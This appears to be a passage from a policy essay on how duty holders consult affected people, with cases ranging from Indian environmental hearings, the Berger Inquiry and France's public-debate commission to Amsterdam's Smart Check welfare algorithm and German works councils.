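Hearings can also go wrong when the duty holder and the public want to discuss different things. *Meta-analysis of EIA public hearings in the state of Gujarat, India* (2014) examined the records of 100 hearings held between 2007 and 2012 for drug factories, cement plants, highways, oil and gas exploration, and power stations. Only 33% of the issues local people raised were environmental. Another 21% were social and economic, such as jobs and compensation for land, 13% were about infrastructure such as roads and drinking water, and 12% were about the company's track record. Jobs were the biggest issue in three of the five industries.

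The true environmental share was probably lower, because the researchers left out hearings where nobody raised an environmental concern. They also left out comments from campaign groups and officials, so the figures describe only local residents.

The researchers conclude that the hearings are not serving their environmental purpose, and want the government to deal with jobs and compensation separately, through wider plans and policies. But the company had already chosen the site and the technology, so villagers may have asked for jobs because jobs were still negotiable. This would fit the researchers' finding that companies offered few alternatives and often did not share them with the public, even though people at the highway hearings asked about other routes.

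If that is right, moving the hearing earlier would change what people talk about, and Pande and Sudarshan, who had no data on jobs, could have missed the main effect of Indian hearings. Discussing jobs and pollution separately could still help, because a company can use the promise of jobs to distract people from pollution. But a duty holder that doesn't allow discussion of jobs at the only hearing villagers get will miss what they care about most.

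Villagers also raised points that an assessment of a single plant can easily overlook. They asked about closure orders against factories that wanted to expand, and about the combined pollution once every plant in an area was running.

### Organisations and representatives

An organisation can read a report that its members don't have time to read. In 2023, Malaysia's Department of Environment published a report of more than 1,000 pages on a new airport for Tioman Island. The conservation group Reef Check Malaysia, which had worked on the island since 2014, visited seven villages to explain the report and asked specialists elsewhere to study it. The group suggested that villagers who objected mention the noise. It didn't know that the department would ignore such a comment unless the writer showed that the noise measures proposed in the report would fail.

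Reef Check expected the airport to harm wildlife and fishing, so an islander who wanted the airport would have needed someone else to speak for her. A duty holder that hears only a few organisations should therefore choose some that disagree with each other. A regulator could choose the organisations, or they could put themselves forward, so that the duty holder doesn't pick only friendly ones. Malaysian consultants must talk to designated environmental groups, which at least limits their freedom to avoid critics.

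Unlike many campaign groups, representatives can be replaced by the people they speak for. A drivers' union can speak for bus drivers, and a tribal government for its members, in a way that no randomly chosen resident can. Snohomish County has three federally recognised tribes, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. A representative with a mandate may still know little about the subject. Jared Mead, a county council member, told a reporter that most elected officials, himself included, don't come close to knowing how government uses AI (Sanford 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*).

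### Selection by lot

That was one of Mead's reasons for supporting a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who study a question and make recommendations. The county council had voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold one (The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*). Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, organised it. Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to people on the voter and tax lists, and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address (Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). It then chose a group from those who replied to match the county's population.

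National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May, but the reporters who covered the assembly counted 29 members. The voting suggests that 29 is closer to the number who finished. One recommendation got 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29, while no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%.

The members met over three weekends for about 40 hours. Each got $500 and free childcare, and eight facilitators ran the discussions. The members heard from professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from any county staff, who would have to follow the new rules. The county's executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

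A recommendation needed 80% of the votes to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. The members wanted humans to make all final decisions, county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and the county to set up an oversight board that includes residents. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, it failed by one vote. The final report still lists it among several dozen proposals with "broad support".

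The council had agreed in advance to receive the recommendations and respond to them. Assembly members presented their report on 8 July, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Mead had said beforehand that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed the report away. By early December there was no public report of the council adopting or rejecting any of the 35 recommendations. Nobody can yet say whether the assembly changed anything, however well it chose its members.

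The assembly did bring in people who would never have come to a council meeting. But a lottery can miss small groups. If 3% of residents depend on a disability benefit, the chance that a random group of 29 contains none of them is:

0.97²⁹ ≈ 41%

If an organiser picks 30 residents at random, there is about a 75% chance that none of them will belong to a group that makes up 1% of residents. The organiser can reserve places for the group, but only if it already knows that the group matters. It can also draw names at random from a different list. A transport company that wants to know about failing travel passes would learn more from 30 randomly chosen pass holders than from 30 randomly chosen residents.

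The right method therefore depends on what the consultation is for. A duty holder that needs information should consult the people who have it, even if they are unrepresentative. If the aim is to protect people, it should start with those who could be hurt most. A lottery is most useful for legitimacy, because randomly chosen people are harder to dismiss as the usual complainers. The bus company could reasonably combine these methods by first hearing the disabled passengers' group and the drivers' union, then giving what they said to a group of passengers chosen by lot.

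### People nobody can identify in advance

All four methods work best when somebody can identify the affected people. With general-purpose software, this is often impossible at the start. KNKX reports that city workers in Washington used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. When OpenAI was designing ChatGPT, nobody could have listed the residents who would get those emails. Those residents were in much the same position as the future tenants in Massachusetts, who could not speak because they didn't yet live there.

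One remedy is to split the duty to consult between the developer and each buyer. The developer can ask about things that are the same in every use, such as what happens to the data people type in. Each buyer then asks about its own use. A county, for example, knows who its residents are even if the developer doesn't. But the developer has usually settled the design by the time buyers consult, so the county can decide not to use a chatbot for emails but can't retrain it.

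The developer can also ask people who have already dealt with similar software, such as passengers in another city who got wrongful fines. They know how such systems fail, though they can't tell the developer about uses nobody has thought of. When nobody knows whom the software will hurt, a lottery has an advantage, because a random member of the public is a more reasonable stand-in for those people than usual. The lottery can draw from a county, a country or, for a global assembly on AI, the whole world. But some groups will still be at higher risk than others, and the organiser has to guess which.

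The most reliable remedy is to consult again once people have been affected, as Ghana does when it publishes monitoring results after a project has begun. A county that starts using a chatbot to answer emails could write six months later to 200 randomly chosen people who received the chatbot's answers and ask what went wrong. This works only if the county can still change or drop the software, so it has to negotiate that right before signing the contract.

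## Giving participants information, money and an independent organiser

People who are consulted early and know the problem well may still be unable to judge a proposal. The duty holder usually has the data and the experts, and it also runs the meeting.

Suppose the bus company invites passengers before it signs anything and tells them the camera software is "99% accurate". The supplier's test report, which only the company has, says more. The software flags 90% of the people who haven't paid, but also 1% of those who have. If passengers make 100,000 trips a day and don't pay for 5% of them, then:

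correct flags = 5,000 × 0.90 = 4,500

wrong flags = 95,000 × 0.01 = 950

share of flags that are wrong = 950 ÷ 5,450 ≈ 17%

The company's claim is roughly true, since the software classifies nearly 99% of trips correctly. But about one fine in six would go to somebody who had paid.

To find this out, passengers need to be told the two error rates. They also need money for a statistician who can do the calculation and ask whether the supplier tested any travel passes. An independent organiser can then put the result on the agenda and in the final report. If the company ran the evening, it could spend most of the time on a presentation about the cameras.

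Money matters most where an authority or a court gives weight only to technical evidence. *Evaluation of the Public Participation Process in Promoting Better Environmental Decision-Making* (2023), a South African law thesis, describes a case that an angling association lost because it lacked exhaustive scientific evidence. The villagers on Tioman Island had the airport report but also needed specialists to challenge its noise measures.

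### The Berger Inquiry

Canada's Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry is the best-known case in which outsiders had information, money and an independent organiser. In March 1974 the federal government appointed Thomas Berger, a judge from British Columbia, to study two proposals for piping natural gas out of the Arctic. The government probably didn't expect much trouble. *The Origins and Legacy of the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry* (2025), published by NiCHE, a Canadian network of environmental historians, says officials favoured a separate inquiry partly to protect their department's control over "its turf" in the north. The government may also have hoped that a narrow, regional process would deflect opposition.

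Berger began by holding hearings on how to run the inquiry. Its preliminary materials (Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry, 1975) record disputes over the inquiry's timing, the location of hearings, money for intervenors (the outside groups that take a formal part) and access to government and industry information. Berger issued his first rulings in July 1974. People could therefore argue about the procedure while it could still be changed, which few duty holders allow.

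The historian Loo's *Travels with Tom* explains that Berger required both the pipeline companies and the intervenors to disclose all their studies. Environmental and Indigenous organisations also received money to bring their own expert witnesses, which had never happened before, according to *Berger Inquiry*, a teaching resource from the University of British Columbia's Indigenous Foundations. Together, the funding and the disclosure rule allowed these groups' experts to examine the companies' evidence.

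Fourteen groups became full participants, according to UBC's *The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry*. Experts testified at formal hearings in Yellowknife. Berger also travelled to all 35 communities in the region to hear residents, and went to cities in southern Canada. In Old Crow, 81 of the settlement's 250 people spoke (NWT Timeline's *The Berger Inquiry*). They had a great deal at stake, but they also didn't have to fly to Yellowknife to be heard.

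In his 1977 report, Berger concluded that a pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley was feasible, but that construction should wait until there had been further study and the government had settled Indigenous land claims. He recommended a ten-year delay for this. He opposed any pipeline across the northern Yukon because of its caribou (The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Berger Commission*). This was more useful than a simple yes or no, because the government learned from it which route to rule out and what to do before using the other.

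The three resources don't fully explain the inquiry's influence. Berger could only recommend, so the government had to be willing to listen, and it had other reasons to do so. In 1973 the Supreme Court of Canada had accepted that Aboriginal title to land could exist in Canadian law, which made it riskier to build first and settle the claims later. The government also had an alternative, a pipeline along the Alaska Highway, which it backed in 1977, so it could accept a delay in the Mackenzie Valley without giving up on Arctic gas.

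The inquiry also came at an unusual moment for the people it heard. UBC Wiki's *Berger Inquiry* summarises one scholarly explanation, which attributes the inquiry's prominence to its part in transforming social relations within the valley's Indigenous societies. Berger himself also mattered, because he turned the regional inquiry the government gave him into a national argument about development, which a more cautious judge might not have done.

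The inquiry's effect on procedure is easier to trace. According to ABlawg (2016), a Canadian legal blog, the northern pipeline reviews produced milestone decisions on intervenor funding, the impartiality of decision makers, and community hearings to receive traditional knowledge. A later government can copy these without Berger or a land claims crisis, though it shouldn't expect the same result.

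### France's independent organiser

France has a permanent independent organiser, the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP). A 1995 law created it, and it became an independent authority in 2002. Developers of the largest projects must go to the commission while it is still undecided whether to build at all. A new motorway, for example, qualifies if it costs more than €455 million or is more than 40 kilometres long.

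The CNDP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) describes two procedures. In a full public debate, the commission appoints a team that runs the debate for four to six months and writes the report. The developer supplies documents and answers questions, but does not choose the agenda or summarise what people said. The commission can order independent expert studies, but may not give an opinion on the project. In the lighter procedure, the developer runs the consultation for between 15 days and three months, under a guarantor whom the commission appoints from a list of 235.

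The developer still makes the final decision. After a full debate, French law gives the developer three months from the publication of the commission's assessment to announce whether and how the project will continue. The developer must also explain which of the public's views it accepts. For two nuclear reactors planned at Gravelines, near Dunkirk, the commission published its assessment on 17 March 2025 and the developers responded on 20 May.

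That debate cost about €1.62 million, of which the developers paid €1.47 million, for a project estimated at €16.9 billion. That is about one cent for every €100 of the project's cost, so expense is a weak objection to using an independent organiser for very large projects. The debate had another weakness. Some participants thought national politicians had already settled on nuclear power before local people had finished discussing it, and an independent organiser can't reopen such a decision.

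It is harder to tell how often these debates change a project. According to cdurable.info's *Grand témoin Jacques Archimbaud* (2025), a defence of the commission, developers abandon a third of projects, change a third very deeply, mostly in size, and continue with the rest as planned. Jean, Brenon and colleagues (2026), in *Débats publics autour des grandes infrastructures vertes*, found less change. They studied 17 green infrastructure projects that went through one of the commission's two procedures between 2019 and 2025, and counted six (35%) as cancelled or heavily amended.

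Both counts include changes that may have had nothing to do with the public. Jean and colleagues warn about this, citing ProLogium, a battery company that revised its plans for a factory in Dunkirk mainly because the technology had changed. Their project list describes five others as abandoned, reworked or substantially changed, so ProLogium is probably the sixth. Without it, the share falls to 29%.

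Jean and colleagues chose 17 of the 31 green projects that the commission was following, partly because these had enough comments to analyse. The sample therefore probably favours contested projects, which developers are also most likely to change. But only two of the 17 were complete, and companies or the state could still change or cancel the rest, so the final share could be higher.

Some of the individual changes are much more convincing than the count. The developers of a wind farm off Nouvelle-Aquitaine, on the Atlantic coast, moved it further out to sea and outside a marine park, as participants had asked, and adopted most of the recommendations in the debate's report. But the developers of two other offshore wind projects, in southern Brittany and Normandy, had not modified either by the time of the study, although each drew more than 4,000 participants.

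Jean and colleagues also found that people took part more in richer areas with more pensioners, and that projects seemed to go ahead unchanged more easily where unemployment was high. Developers might therefore be responding to organised local opposition that would have existed anyway, rather than to the debate itself. France's cost thresholds could help to separate these effects. A researcher could compare motorways just above €455 million with those just below it, much as Pande and Sudarshan compared Indian mines. The researcher would first have to check whether developers had trimmed their budgets to stay under the threshold.

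The commission is independent of developers, but politicians can still reduce its role. To speed up industrial projects, the government published a draft decree in December 2024 that would end the duty to refer them to the commission (Les EPL's *Projets industriels* (2024)). Under the draft, developers could still hold the milder kind of consultation. The commission's report on 2025 still lists industrial facilities among the projects it covers, but in September 2025 the government consulted on another decree changing the criteria for referral. That consultation received 30 contributions, according to the Ministère chargé de l'environnement's *Synthèse des observations du public* (2025).

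Members of parliament went further. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° II-CF1235* proposed halving the €4.2 million set aside for the commission in the 2025 budget, and its *Amendement n° II-CD23* proposed abolishing the commission. The commission survived, and 182 of its procedures were under way during 2025.

Its critics argue that debates waste time without really changing projects, and that committed opponents exploit them. Archimbaud replies that the developer loses no time because engineering, financial and legal work continues during the debate. That is plausible for work the developer would have done anyway, but less so for a project whose design has to change afterwards. If a third of projects do change substantially, effective debates probably cause some delay.

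### New York's missing list

New York City gave a group of experts almost none of what Berger's participants had. In August 2017 a council member, James Vacca, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing. According to Richardson (2019) in *Confronting Black Boxes*, a later draft dropped the source code requirement but required the mayor to publish a list of all the systems. The final version, which the council passed by 47 votes to none, dropped the list as well and only created a task force to recommend rules for the systems.

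The task force had 17 members and three chairs, all unpaid. The chairs were city officials, including the head of the mayor's operations office, so the city was running an examination of itself. The members could not order agencies to give them information.

In April 2019, almost a year after the task force began, two of its members, Stoyanovich and Barocas, told the city council, "To date, the City has not identified even a single system" (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). The city had mentioned two possible examples only the day before. The members had also designed a card on which agencies could describe each system, but the city made them abandon it, and they never learned why.

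The chairs told the same hearing that the city did not plan to produce a list. Later that month, at the task force's first public forum, members confirmed that they still had none, according to S.T.O.P. (2019), an anti-surveillance campaign group. Without one, the public could hardly comment usefully on the systems.

The official report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) gives the city's side. The law defined an automated decision system so broadly that it could include a spreadsheet that adds up numbers. Members spent months on the definition but never agreed on a replacement. Some also worried about privacy, security and suppliers' secrets.

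These were real difficulties, but the city could have begun with the 20 systems that affected people most and left the question of spreadsheets until later. AI Now, the institute that published Richardson's account, compiled a partial list in April 2019 from press reports and public documents. Richardson and AI Now had campaigned for more disclosure, so their account is not neutral. But the official report confirms the dispute, and states that the task force eventually reviewed four systems, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

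The task force collected more than 400 recommendations and agreed on some general ones, such as publishing information about important systems "where legally permissible". The exercise had some effect, since the mayor created a post for an official to manage the city's algorithms when the report came out in November 2019. But task force members never got the specific information they had asked for about most of the systems the city was already using.

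Stoyanovich and Barocas suggested amending the law to let members demand information, which would have helped them more than another year of meetings. A simpler remedy is to require the duty holder to hand over the list before the consultation period starts, so that any delay uses up the duty holder's time instead of the participants'.

### Standing representatives

A county or agency that buys many AI systems can't hold a Berger Inquiry for each one. Lenhart (2026) proposes a cheaper approach in *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, published in June 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. US agencies would train and pay people who have been subject to automated decisions, and consult them regularly. For hiring software, these could be job applicants whom such software has screened.

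The representatives would advise the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, on what risks to look for and how to test a system before awarding a contract. They would also help NIST, the federal standards institute, draft standards for particular uses of AI. Lenhart wants Congress to write similar programmes into future AI laws.

Participants could be asked how many errors are acceptable. In the bus example, an engineer can calculate that 17% of the fines would be wrong, but can't determine through engineering whether that is tolerable. A passenger who has spent three evenings appealing against a wrongful fine knows something about the trouble each error causes.

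The model is the Patient Representative Program of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States. The FDA began to involve patients formally in 1988, after people with AIDS demanded a say in how companies tested drugs. The first patient representative joined an advisory committee in 1993, and Congress put the programme into law in 2012. It now has more than 200 representatives, including carers and members of patient groups. They advise, for example, on which outcomes a trial should measure and how much risk patients would accept for relief. The FDA trains them and covers their travel and lost pay.

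Lenhart quotes FDA employees who say that patients ask questions that "would never be raised" otherwise, and reports that some clinicians have changed how they think. This is encouraging, but it comes mostly from people inside the programme. Patients have complained that they don't know what effect they have on decisions, and Lenhart acknowledges that people will long dispute how to measure that effect. The programme's long life is good evidence that an agency can recruit, train and pay patients, but weak evidence that they change which drugs it approves.

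In the AI version, the agency could measure representatives' influence from the start. Before and after each meeting, officials would write down which tests they planned to require and which error rates they would accept, and give reasons for any change. If the agency also left representatives out of some randomly chosen purchases, an evaluator could compare those purchases with the rest.

The programme would be harder to run outside medicine. Patients usually know which drug they are taking, but people often don't know that software rejected their application, so the agency would struggle to find people with relevant experience. The representatives would have information and money but no independent organiser, because the agency would choose them and run the meetings.

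### Sharing confidential material

Duty holders often refuse to share documents because they contain trade secrets, personal data or security details. These reasons can be genuine, but they seldom justify withholding everything. New York could have published the name and purpose of each system without revealing any code or anyone's address. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that privacy and security mattered, but objected to the city using them as "blanket reasons" for withholding basic facts.

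A duty holder can share confidential material in at least three ways.

| Method | Who sees the material | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Everyone, except for the blacked-out parts | The duty holder usually chooses what to black out |
| Secure reading room | Approved experts, who read on site and take no copies | Experts can't easily test the data or ask colleagues about it |
| Cleared representatives | A few people who have promised secrecy | They can't tell the people they represent everything they saw |

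Redaction should be the first option because it keeps the most information public. It works best if someone independent, such as the organiser or a regulator, can see the full document and overrule unnecessary deletions. The bus company might reasonably black out the supplier's source code, but not the date of the contract or the error rates.

A reading room suits material that only a specialist could use. The passengers' statistician could go to the company's office and read the supplier's full test data on a computer with no internet connection. But if the file doesn't include the test method, the statistician couldn't tell from the results alone that the supplier never tested travel passes in poor light, for example. The statistician also needs the right to ask questions and request a new test.

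The FDA uses the third method, typically appointing patient representatives as temporary government employees, which gives them access to confidential information (FDA). The conflict-of-interest rules for these employees have made it hard for patients to work with both the agency and drug companies. Strict rules protect the agency's information, but they can also exclude the people who know most about a treatment.

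Secrecy also means that passengers have to trust a cleared representative who says the cameras are acceptable but can't explain why. So the parties should agree in advance on what the representative may publish. For example, the representative could report that "the software wrongly flags pass holders three times as often as other passengers" without revealing any code. The company could ask the organiser to remove a secret from the text, but not a conclusion it dislikes. Outside testers of frontier models need similar terms.

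### Keeping funded participants independent

Paying participants can also make them less independent. Suppose the disabled passengers' group receives €60,000 of its €100,000 yearly income from the bus company for taking part in consultations. If it calls the cameras unacceptable, it risks losing most of its budget and perhaps two members of staff. Even an honest group may then word its criticism more cautiously.

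People can criticise their funders, as Schoeman did in research that Transnet funded. But a researcher with a university post risks less by disappointing a sponsor than a small charity does.

The simplest protection is to stop the duty holder from deciding who gets the money. The duty holder can pay a fixed sum to the independent organiser, which then chooses the groups and publishes the amounts. The organiser should commit the money before anyone states a position, and pay it whatever each group concludes. There are working arrangements to copy, since Sweden has funded groups to study nuclear waste and some works councils can hire experts at the employer's expense.

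Some groups may become dependent on consultation, even if no single company controls their income. A group that relies on fees for attending meetings has a reason to want more meetings and to avoid calling a process pointless. Jean and colleagues cite French critics who say consultation has become a market for consultants, and others who describe the professionalisation of public debate. The same could happen to standing representatives as they come to know the officials better than the people they speak for.

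Fixed terms would help, though an agency that replaces everyone every year loses the experience it has paid for. Three-year terms, with a third of the places changing each year, would bring in new participants and keep some of that experience. An organiser could also reserve part of the money for groups that have never taken part, including some that want to boycott the process and need an expert to explain why.

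## Answering what was said and deciding who can stop a project

Even if a well-funded passengers' group proves that one fine in six will be wrong, the bus company may still go ahead with the cameras. That depends on what the company must do with the advice and whether anyone can stop the project. These are the main options, from weakest to strongest.

| What the rule requires | Example | How a duty holder can still ignore people |
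|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the consultation | GDPR, Article 35(9) | File the comments |
| A summary of what people said | The EDPB's draft form, where an organisation uses it | Summarise accurately and change nothing |
| A reply to each point | US environmental impact statements | Write long replies that defend the plan |
| Written reasons for departing from advice | Amsterdam's district committees | Give reasons that nobody can check |
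| A vote by elected officials | Oakland's surveillance ordinance | Rely on a friendly majority |
| Co-determination | German works councils | Keep the measure outside the subjects the law lists |
| A veto | Swedish municipalities, on nuclear waste | Look for a place that will agree |

The table ranks formal power, which isn't the same as influence. Denver's planners changed their plan without being required to, while a city council whose vote is required may approve everything it receives.

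A duty to respond requires the duty holder to say publicly what it did about each main point raised in the consultation, and why. The duty holder still makes the decision, but a court or regulator can review its stated reasons. This matters in the cost model because a substantive consultation is worthwhile for the duty holder only if the court can tell it from a token one.

### A good reply and a bad one

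Suppose the disabled passengers' group asks the bus company to test the cameras on one route for three months before fitting them to every bus. It thinks the software will treat members whose passes fail on the card reader as people who haven't paid. The company could reply like this:

> We thank the group for its valuable contribution. Accessibility is a priority for us, and we will monitor the system closely after launch.

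Or like this:

> We will start with 60 buses on five routes instead of limiting the test to one route, whose 12 buses carry too few pass holders to measure the error rate in three months. In the supplier's test, which we publish today, the software wrongly flagged 3% of pass holders and 1% of other passengers, so an inspector will check every case before we send a fine. On 1 October the board will decide whether to extend the system to the other 340 buses. It will not do so if the error rate for pass holders is still above 1%.

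The second reply also turns down the request, but the group can check it. A statistician can say whether 12 buses are too few, and on 1 October anyone can compare the error rate with the promise. The first reply would fit almost any comment on any project, which is a quick way to recognise a bad reply.

The company should publish its replies before the board votes, while the board can still disagree with them. It needs only one reply per distinct point. But a duty to respond can produce defensive writing, like the long replies to legal comments that Shapiro found, so somebody has to act on a bad reply. A document from Rotterdam's city government (Gemeente Rotterdam) on the role of neighbourhood councils describes one possible way. If officials ignore a council's advice or don't answer, the council can take the matter to elected politicians.

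### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients earlier than most cities do, but could reject their advice without giving reasons. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, an algorithm that selected benefit applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, follows the project to its end. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefits. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

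In the autumn of 2021, staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council told the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everybody's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. The council also objected to treating age as a sign of risk, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform.

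The city removed age and some other variables and carried on, so the consultation was substantive on the variables. It is less clear whether the council could ever have stopped the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that governed the council, required the city's executive to weigh the council's advice "expressly", but not to explain a refusal. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check. If the city shared that view, it had little reason to reconsider.

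Amsterdam gives some other advisers more power. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsverordening stadsdelen en stadsgebied Amsterdam 2022 in verband met evaluatie 2025* (2025), a district's executive board must follow advice that a majority of the district's elected committee supports, provided the advice fits city policy and the budget. The board can depart from it only in writing and for very weighty reasons. The Participation Council is unelected, which is a fair reason to give it less power than a district committee but not to leave the 3% argument without a written answer.

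The tests went badly, then well, then badly again.

| Who or what did the screening | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, tested in 2022 | Men and non-Dutch nationals; people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men; almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationals |
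| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

To correct the first model, the city made past faulty applications from people with non-Western nationality count for less in training, and those from Westerners count for more. This worked on the test data, but in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, also found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, while the share that found a real problem barely changed.

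By contrast, openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications, which weakens both verdicts on accuracy. I find the Lighthouse account more convincing because Lighthouse publishes its data, though the city ran the analyses and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

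Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Stopping in March 2022 would have saved part of this and spared some applicants a pointless investigation. But the city might then never have measured the bias of its own caseworkers, whose methods it has now gone back to using. The Participation Council was right about the risk of discrimination, but the failed pilot doesn't show whether screening everyone would be proportionate if the software worked.

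Elected politicians could have considered that question, but the city council heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. A required vote in spring 2022 would have put the recipients' objection before people who could stop the project.

In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly, and there is no sign that Smart Check played a part. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a replacement a year later. The executive still only has to weigh its advice. The city bars former members from joining, saying this gives others a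 turn, so the new council starts without anyone who worked on the Smart Check objection.

### Oakland and San Diego

Some American cities require the vote that Amsterdam didn't hold. In Oakland, California, a 2017 draft of the surveillance ordinance (City of Oakland, 2017) required departments to get the city council's approval before they bought, used or accepted grants for surveillance technology. The department had to write an impact report and a use policy, and the council had to find that the benefits outweighed the costs. Technology already in use needed a similar review. Individuals could also ask a court for an injunction. The council passed the ordinance in 2018.

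Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, which reviews these proposals, has nine unpaid volunteers and can only advise. Yet a book extract in the San Francisco Public Press (2018) called it a meaningful check on city agencies, most often the police. Part of its influence comes before any vote, because a department that expects hard questions can fix its policy first. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reports that staff often get a crash course in privacy by filling in the impact statements.

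San Diego copied the model after a dispute over its smart streetlights. The city had installed them to monitor traffic, but the police then used their video (Cities Today). In November 2020 the council voted unanimously for a surveillance ordinance and a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board (Wray, 2020, *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*). In 2023 the board recommended against a police plan for new streetlight cameras with number-plate readers, but the council approved the plan that August. In 2024 the council narrowed the ordinance.

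Timing is the likelier explanation for the difference, since formal power is the same in both cities, where the bodies advise and the councils decide. Oakland's commission began work in 2016, before the city's ordinance existed, and had time to settle policies with departments. San Diego's board began after its ordinance, with a large stock of existing technology to review. The San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst had warned that the city's operations could suffer if existing technologies weren't approved. A council will usually overrule nine volunteers if the alternative is to switch off something the police already use.

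The difference is also smaller than Oakland's early reputation suggests. In December 2025 the city council approved a contract with the camera company Flock Safety that the commission had opposed. A vote by elected politicians makes them publicly responsible for the decision, but when most voters want more police cameras, it does little to protect the people those cameras record.

### German works councils

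In Germany, the works council that employees elect to represent them at their workplace has a right of co-determination over technical devices for monitoring their behaviour or performance. Under the Works Constitution Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, the employer can't introduce such a device until the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides in its place, so the right doesn't depend on a majority of politicians.

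Each side appoints the same number of committee members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair or have the labour court appoint one. The committee first votes without the chair. If the vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement, and the employer pays for the process.

This makes co-determination weaker than a veto, and probably less wasteful. Suppose a monitoring system is worth €2 million to an employer. Representatives with a veto could demand nearly all of that for their consent, but a works council can't, because the employer can go to the committee. If both sides expect the committee to require safeguards costing €300,000, and the proceedings to cost the employer €100,000 in fees and delay, the employer will refuse any deal that costs more than €400,000. If a longer delay raised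 the cost of the proceedings to €1 million, the limit would be €1.3 million. Slow arbitration therefore gives the works council more bargaining power without making its objections any better.

The Act normally requires a works council to show that it needs an outside expert, but it presumes this need when the council has to assess AI. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, confirms that the employer pays for the expert. It adds that a works council can ask a court to suspend a system that went live without its agreement, much as French courts have suspended workplace AI.

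A 2024 case in Hamburg shows a limit of this right. A medical technology manufacturer published guidelines on its intranet that let staff choose to use ChatGPT at work through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert (2024)). The works council asked for an injunction, which the labour court refused on 16 January. Bird & Bird, a law firm, explains that the court relied heavily on the fact that use was voluntary and only through a browser. The employer could not see what staff typed, so it could not use the tool to monitor them.

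According to Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024), the ruling covers employers that provide no AI infrastructure of their own. A company account that logs each employee's prompts would probably need the works council's agreement. The ruling makes sense because the right at issue concerns monitoring, but staff may worry about ChatGPT for other reasons, such as losing their jobs. On those subjects the council mostly has weaker rights. The employer must consult it on plans to use AI, early enough for its suggestions to count. An employer that rejects the council's proposals for protecting jobs must give reasons, in writing where the workplace has more than 100 employees.

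Works councils also represent only employees. They can negotiate over software that times a call-centre worker's breaks, but not on behalf of a customer whose complaint the software rejects.

### Nuclear waste in Sweden

Swedish municipalities have something closer to a veto. The national government normally needs the municipal council's consent before it can approve a nuclear waste facility, though the law allows it to override a refusal in exceptional cases. SKB, the waste company owned by the nuclear power firms, also looked for municipalities willing to let it investigate a site. Voters in Storuman and Malå, in the north, rejected further investigation in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left.

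It later concentrated on two municipalities that already had nuclear plants, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar. Östhammar's council agreed to the repository in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022.

Funding made the veto more useful. A fund financed by the nuclear companies covered the municipalities' costs of following the project, and from 2005 it also supported environmental organisations. Those organisations questioned whether the copper canisters would corrode. In January 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository without more evidence on the canisters, which SKB then had to provide. Without experts, a municipality with a veto would have had to trust the company's answer or refuse out of caution.

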